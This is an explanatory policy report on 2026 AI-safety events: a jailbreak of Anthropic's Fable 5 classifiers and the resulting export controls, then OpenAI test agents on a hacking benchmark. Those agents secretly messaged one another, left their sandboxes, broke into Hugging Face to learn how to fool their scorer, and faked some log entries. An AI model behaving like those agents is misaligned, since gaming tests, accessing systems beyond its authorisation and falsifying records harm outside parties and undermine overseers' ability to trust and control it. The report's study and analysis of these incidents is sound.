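Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS, and builds competing models. Its investment gave it a strong reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic and stood to gain from its trouble. Its interest as a cloud supplier is mixed, since it earns money when customers use Fable, but hackers using Fable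 might attack its customers. When Fable returned, AWS wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that it was "excited" to offer the model again.

Officials therefore needed to be only slightly skeptical of Amazon's report, much as they would be of an admission. But a source can be credible about whether a jailbreak works without being credible about how much harm it could do. Amazon has declined to share what it told the government, so the public can't tell whether Jassy exaggerated the danger or officials read too much into what he said.

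A White House official told Politico that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". The NSA had no commercial stake, but it had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Nobody has published what the agency confirmed. It could have established within hours that the jailbreak worked, but it would have needed more testing to find out what else an attacker could do with it.

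### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. As a result, someone can get past the classifiers and obtain only help that Anthropic wouldn't have minded giving, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

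Anthropic put Amazon's discovery in the minor category. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

Administration officials described something far worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. No evidence for this has become public, though if it was true, the government had good reason to act. Six companies finding the same jailbreak would mainly show that it was easy to find.

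Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that Fable had done ordinary defensive work that security teams need every day. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A source told Axios, for *They screwed us* (2026), that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether other models can find the same flaws, and any official with Amazon's report could have had someone test that.

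Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the jailbroken Fable is better than GPT-5.5 at finding difficult flaws. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code whose flaws were already known or had been planted, and Anthropic called the known ones minor. Two models can both find easy flaws even if one is better at finding hard ones. A more useful test would have given the jailbroken Fable code with flaws that GPT-5.5 misses. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test like this.

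After the order, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Ratings run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and depend on four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find the jailbreak. If it adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other three. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous, but a model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

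Amazon's jailbreak would score 0 on this scale going by Anthropic's evidence, and near the top going by the officials' description. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the scale makes Anthropic's main argument decisive. It is still the right place to start, because blocking an ability in Fable protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from a model they can download.

| What an official needed to know | Who could have said |
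|---|---|
| Could the jailbroken Fable find flaws that other public models miss? | CAISI or the NSA, by giving several models the same code |
| Did the technique help with one task or many? | CAISI, or UK AISI, which had already reviewed Fable |
| How much skill and work did an attack still require? | The NSA or CISA |
| Was anyone already using it? | Anthropic, which kept 30 days of Fable customers' data, and the intelligence agencies |

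Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, oversaw a team of model testers at CAISI, but none of the eight officials Politico names as taking part in the calls or the morning meeting worked there. CAISI later tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the company's case, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

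### Can any model be immune?

Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no known technique prevents this. Anthropic has an obvious interest in agreeing with them, but UK AISI, which has no such interest, found the same after two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving but every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable.

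OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a worse failure on record. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI provided. The government did not put export controls on GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so posed less risk, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model. The principle is sound, because a small hole in the safeguards of a very dangerous model can matter more than a large one in a harmless model. But GPT-5.5 was not harmless, since it had come close to Mythos on several hacking tests.

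If testers can find some jailbreak in almost any model, finding one is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are unusually bad. Suppose an official thought there was a 10% chance that Fable's safeguards were badly flawed. Suppose also that testers would find a minor jailbreak within days 95% of the time if the safeguards were badly flawed and 80% of the time if they weren't. Learning of a minor jailbreak should then raise the official's estimate from 10% to about 12%. If testers would find a universal jailbreak 50% of the time with badly flawed safeguards and 2% of the time otherwise, learning of one should raise the estimate from 10% to about 74%.

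A safeguard can also work very well without stopping every attempt. If it blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But those attempts also give the company many chances to notice and close the account, which is why Anthropic combines its classifiers with monitoring. An official who wants to reduce harm should ask how much effort an attack takes and how quickly the company would catch it.

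### Why the administration acted

Much of the government's alarm came from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had withheld Mythos from the public as too dangerous. A senior White House official told Politico that Amodei had compared the dangers of Anthropic's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and that officials were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down over a known weakness. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, wrote that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

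Mythos was dangerous, as officials believed, but they wrongly assumed that any gap in Fable's safeguards gave an attacker all of Mythos's capabilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find jailbreaks and that most would be narrow. But a comparison with a nuclear bomb is much easier to remember than a distinction between kinds of jailbreak, and the company did not publish its detailed explanation of that distinction until 30 June.

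The administration also had a good argument for a short pause. Taking Fable down for a few days would have lost Anthropic some revenue and annoyed its customers, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. That difference could justify a pause even if serious harm was unlikely. Officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of an executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government before release. They feared that the voluntary system would mean little if Anthropic could dismiss the first serious concern.

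The two sides disagree about what the government asked for. The senior official said export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. The officials who spoke to Politico gave a milder account, in which he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Anthropic denies ever refusing to fix anything.

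Suspected Chinese access added to the distrust. A few weeks earlier the government had approved Mythos access for 111 more organisations, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to Axios, the White House then threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the firm off without any such threat. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

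This suspicion became more alarming when it was repeated. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one source who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. A day later, Nolan wrote that, according to the same Semafor report, such a group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Semafor's updated article doesn't say that. An official who read only Nolan's version would have thought that China was already exploiting Fable.

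Suspicions about a Mythos customer are a reason to screen customers more carefully, but they aren't evidence about Fable's safeguards. They do help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from defenders, because Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards. But officials who feared that the wrong foreigners had Mythos would have wanted to restrict both. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

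### The case against the order

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. This is hard to dispute, since UK AISI had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every model it had tested.

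Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and it had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while China's models were advancing quickly. They know how defenders use these models, so their argument about lost tools deserves weight. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so the signatories are a weaker source on the jailbreak itself.

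The letter also went too far in describing Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, accused many of the signatories of having argued the opposite of the letter's claim in April, for money. The signatories could consistently have held that Mythos was exceptional but that Amazon's jailbreak didn't unlock the abilities that made it so. The evidence supports that position better than the letter's.

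Some critics objected to how the government had made its decision. Senator Mark Warner, who thought that export limits on frontier models might sometimes be justified, asked whether national security or hostility to Anthropic had motivated this one. The administration had already fought the company over its Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied any connection. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal authorities behind it were never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now tell the government less about their models. That would be a serious loss, since officials depend on companies to report problems.

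On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on and who took part in them. It also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. An official could have asked these questions on the Friday morning, before the order went out.

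### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks reached an impasse two days later. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also committed to giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign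 nationals.

These terms required much less than a model that nobody can jailbreak. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the workaround had opened all of Mythos's hacking abilities, because a filter aimed mainly at one technique would be a weak fix for that problem. Officials may have come to accept that the jailbreak was narrow, or they may have cared more about early access to Anthropic's next models.

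Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's 99% figure is right, the prediction about a fix was too pessimistic. The prediction about defenders was correct, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

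## The Hugging Face break-in and loss-of-control risk, July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Nobody had told them to do it. Members of Congress first learned about the attack from OpenAI and from news stories that mentioned one or two agents, but about 700 had taken part. The main US measures against AI hacking were designed for attacks directed by a person, and some would not have applied to this one.

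### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that it never planned to release accounted for most of the activity.

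Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

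The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally made impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these. The agents found a shortcut to the correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in gained them nothing.

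METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They got full control of at least one Hugging Face server and took a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed. By 11 July, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

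The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI did not completely lose control of them. It began shutting down the test runs once it noticed them, and Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI lost control because it wasn't watching closely enough, and the agents did not prevent anyone from switching them off. This is much less alarming than a system nobody can stop, although agents left unobserved for a week can do serious damage.

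Some agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. METR found faked entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. That matters for judging their motives, but a person who reads a faked record is misled either way.

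### What Altman told senators

On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible for the attack and announced that Sam Altman would visit Washington. Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, said Altman would give the administration and lawmakers a preview of new models, particularly how the models would affect work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported these plans without mentioning the break-in.

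On 29 July Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno, and he was also due to see Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. He told reporters that he had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus of the meetings (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). His private comments about the hack are not public. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also backed legislation to slow AI development. A law that slowed every company would hurt OpenAI far less than slowing down alone.

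The senators could not have learned the scale of the attack from public sources that day, because it emerged in stages.

| Date (2026) | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its models were responsible and had been looking for test answers |
| 28 July | OpenAI said the models had also used four accounts on other services |
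| 5 August | OpenAI described the agents' secret message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn about the scorer |

Altman himself may not have known the scale. OpenAI was still investigating, and METR's team started work at its offices that same evening. OpenAI's public posts gave no number of agents, and journalists seem to have supplied one. Semafor wrote on the day of the visit that two agents had gone rogue. A month later, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted METR's figure with the "one or two agents" of earlier accounts. The difference matters because an attack by two agents might be a fluke, whereas hundreds joining in shows that the behaviour spread easily once it started.

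Five days before the visit, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

### Who else informed Congress

On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), relies on OpenAI's post and on stories in WIRED, Reuters and Business Insider, and cites no government source. The subcommittee, which oversees the protection of American computer networks, was learning about an attack on an American company from the press and from OpenAI, the attacker's developer.

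Other members of Congress soon had better information. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and the group also questioned Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The letter to OpenAI, from Representative Casar's office, cites a disclosure UK AISI had made six days earlier. In the institute's hacking tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. UK AISI had no product to sell, and its finding showed that the problem extended beyond OpenAI's test set-up and the unreleased model.

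OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to its published reports. Casar (2026) called this insufficient and wrote that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". In its reply, OpenAI didn't say how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or name any law enforcement or other government agency it had told about the attack. Casar also objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators and limited what they could examine. The investigators could not look into the agents' first messages in May or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

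METR was open about most of these limits. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. These are reasons to suspect the report is too gentle with OpenAI, but they don't weaken its finding that the attack was much bigger than people had thought, because that finding hurt the company.

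Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September. Axios reports that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report left out important details. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI the same day to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

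Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that Altman had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) names five witnesses, none of whom worked for a company that builds frontier models. By contrast, three of the four witnesses at the December 2025 hearing on AI espionage had worked for vendors. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave senators the figures for the attack and explained that it was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that models were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them.

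The senators agreed that the incident was serious but disagreed about what to do. Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China, and Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. None of the senators could know how common such incidents were, and Andy Kim pointed out that companies may never report many of them.

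### Had officials underrated the risk?

US officials had focused on misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House committee staff in April on subjects including critical infrastructure security and Chinese copying of American models, an aide told Axios. The aide's summary didn't mention models that act against their developers' wishes. President Trump's executive order of 2 June followed the alarm over Mythos and addressed "AI-enabled cyber attacks", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026).

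The order's voluntary review, which can take up to 30 days before a launch, could catch a dangerous product. But the model that led the July attack would not have gone through it, because OpenAI never meant to launch that model. Screening customers and blocking jailbreaks would not have helped either, because the models had no outside customer and OpenAI itself had weakened their safeguards.

American law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, criminalises unauthorised access only if someone intended it. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) explains that in many of the recent incidents, nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that Congress should consider making developers liable regardless of intent when agents injure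 people or damage critical infrastructure.

Even officials who had read about the July attack sometimes confused misuse with loss of control. Ogles and Ramirez described models "autonomously attacking" a company, but wrote about the limits of guardrails meant to prevent "misuse". At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. A human attacker had used AI to try thousands of passwords, so this was misuse. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution that would work equally well against an agent acting on its own.

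Some officials had separated the risks clearly.

| Measure | Main concern | Would it have covered the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June | AI-enabled cyberattacks | No, because it reviews models before launch |
| "AI Kill Switch Act", proposed in July | AI that escapes human control or threatens lives and infrastructure | Possibly, if officials had known about it in time |
| EU rules, enforced from 2 August | Loss of control and cyber offence, listed separately | Unclear for a model OpenAI used only internally |
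| "SAFE AI Act", outlined in November | Safety plans and disclosure of automated AI research | Partly, depending on the final text |

The EU list comes from McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) describes the Kill Switch bill, which has sponsors from both parties. CyberScoop describes the SAFE AI Act.

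The emphasis on misuse was understandable, because before July officials had seen Anthropic's evidence that hackers were using AI to spy on companies and governments, but nothing as dramatic about agents acting alone. Still, some evidence about agents was available. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. Officials were right to work on misuse first, but they should not have designed their main measures as if it were the only way AI could cause an attack.

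### Do company briefings hide this risk?

In a live demonstration, a model does what the presenter asks on a task it can complete. The trouble in July came mostly from tasks the agents could not complete, and companies would not show senators a model working for days on an impossible task.

Serious misbehaviour may also be too rare to appear in a briefing. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an audience that watches five runs has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. A company that runs 10,000 agents should expect it about ten times. These estimates are valid only if agents act independently. In July, agents picked up goals and methods from one another, so testing each agent alone could have missed the behaviour completely.

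Loss of control also has no simple score. UK AISI could report that Mythos finished a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a result a minister could understand. To understand the July incident, METR's team had to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, using AI tools that it said were often unreliable. An official with half an hour between meetings will find a result like UK AISI's much easier to use.

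Casar asked how many times in the past year OpenAI's internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. The answer would be useful, but it would depend on how thoroughly the company had checked. A company that finds three violations in 1% of its runs may have about 300 in total, while one that finds 30 in half its runs has about 60. An official who compared only the reported numbers would wrongly conclude that the first company had fewer violations.

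The strongest counterevidence is that the companies disclosed these incidents. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", a phrase likely to encourage new regulation. Anthropic said on 31 July that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Altman and Dario Amodei have warned about powerful AI for years, and critics more often accuse them of exaggerating the danger than of hiding it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dismissed such fears in 2025.

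OpenAI's admission is credible because it led to investigations, but it is weaker evidence of openness than it seems. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier and was still investigating, so OpenAI risked having someone else identify its models. OpenAI's first statement (2026) also presented the attack mainly as a sign of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to the company's models. A reader could have concluded that the problem was how good the models were at hacking, and that the solution was to buy access to them.

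OpenAI's first account understated the attack, so the charge of exaggeration doesn't fit this case. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours applying existing laws, made a better objection at a House hearing on 2 December. He said the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the sandboxes, set the goals and supervised the runs. A company has an interest in calling its AI "rogue", because the word makes the model sound powerful and draws attention away from the company's own security. Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat who wants more regulation than Chilson does, made much the same point when he said companies can't blame gaps in their own systems on the strength of their models.

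Human error and loss of control are compatible explanations. OpenAI made mistakes in containing the agents, and the agents then did something nobody wanted. OpenAI is responsible for those mistakes, but people still need to know how dangerous the agents are.

Officials heard plenty of warnings in company briefings that AI might escape human control. But they rarely learned of particular failures in time to act on them, such as the agents that OpenAI staff saw on the internet in May. A general warning gives an official nothing to check, and a sceptic can easily dismiss it as marketing.

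Press coverage also introduced errors. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack only to its own models, but CyberScoop reported in December that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked the company. The story apparently merged two separate disclosures.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic claimed in a report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

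But METR agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. METR also saw non-public examples that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

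An official who heard only that independent experts agreed the risk was low would probably have concluded that the safeguards worked. The reason for the experts' agreement matters because limited ability is a temporary protection, and weak safeguards become riskier as models improve. Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast by October, so a judgment about the models of July may not hold for those of the following spring.

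*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may not recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI. The paper calls the release of autonomous AI models "almost impossible" to reverse, but considers AI companies' influence over governments reversible. It recommends acting before officials are sure that restraint is necessary. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The institute doesn't sell AI, but it had settled on its view of the danger well before this evidence appeared. The argument is still useful to officials who doubt that view, because preparing to monitor AI costs much less than stopping it.

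### What officials said in the autumn

After the attack became public, Trump told reporters, "We're looking at controls", but added that he did not want to stop companies from building new models. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). METR's findings had been public for almost three weeks by then.

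Three weeks later Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). He had become more willing to discuss the danger but not to impose binding rules.

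Trump also discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November. He said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" and gave no details. According to China's account, reported in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

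"Human control" can mean different things. Requiring a person to approve a missile strike would make war safer, but it would not have prevented the July attack, in which agents acted without human approval. To prevent a repeat, a government would need companies to contain their test systems, monitor them continuously and report failures. An official who reads that Washington and Beijing agree on human control should not assume that they have agreed to these measures.

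The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer in a speech on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he called on countries to agree that people must always keep control. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. These measures would address what went wrong at OpenAI, but the compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

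The reasons for these changes are only partly known. In Congress, the link to the Hugging Face break-in is clear. Hawley wrote that he was opening his investigation because of OpenAI's findings, and Van Hollen cited the attack in his request. But Hawley also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that the companies cared more about beating one another than about safety. Staff who criticise their employer or resign over such fears have less to gain from exaggeration than a chief executive does, but their estimates of the risk are still opinions.

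It is much less clear what moved Trump. Several things changed between September and November, including the talks with China and a midterm election in which, according to CyberScoop, a backlash against AI played a prominent part. The Hugging Face attack seems unlikely to have been decisive, because the "hoax" remark came after the worst details were public. Intelligence officials or company leaders may have told him something new in private, or he may have noticed that voters were worried.

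## Government and outside testing of company claims, 2026

In June 2026 the US government began setting up a new voluntary review of the strongest AI models before their release. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Both arrangements can uncover things that a company would leave out of a briefing. But the government does not share its results, so an official outside the review learns more from the evaluators, who can publish theirs.

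### The review before release

The review began with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June after reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The administration had pulled a previous version a few weeks earlier, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026).

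Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the process, which includes a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases such a model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that receive it before the public. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI plays a role in the testing.

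The NSA is a good choice to test company claims because it employs expert hackers and has no model to sell, but it needs access to the models. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that some of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, one of the strongest hacking models in existence. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had finally received the older Mythos Preview, but that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for using it.

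The government tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month and the next. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first limited the model to selected partners. It released the model to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during weeks of talks with Howard Lutnick, Scott Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He didn't describe the changes, so they may have fixed serious flaws or only affected who got the model first.

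The administration later reviewed GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for hacking ability. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

Refusing would have been risky, because in June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI could expect similar treatment if it released a powerful model over officials' objections. The order rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the system as voluntary in form but points to the lasting arrangements behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review period.

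There is a reasonable case for a voluntary system. It started within weeks, while Congress still hasn't passed the basic framework that Altman told Axios he had expected after he testified in 2023. Officials can also change the tests as models improve, without waiting for a new law. And a company may be more willing to hand over an unfinished model if the reviewers promise confidentiality and have no formal power to block it.

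The drawback is that officials can still pressure companies, but companies lack the published standards and right of appeal that a law could provide. A company that wins approval has little reason to complain about the process. Anthropic did complain after the Fable order, and asked for a process set out in law.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 60% of flawed models and never hold up a sound one, a model that passes has about a 4% chance of being flawed. If they catch only 10% of flawed models, the chance is about 9%, hardly better than the 10% with no review. An official who hears that the government has cleared a model needs to know which catch rate is closer to the truth, and can't find out without seeing the tests or their results.

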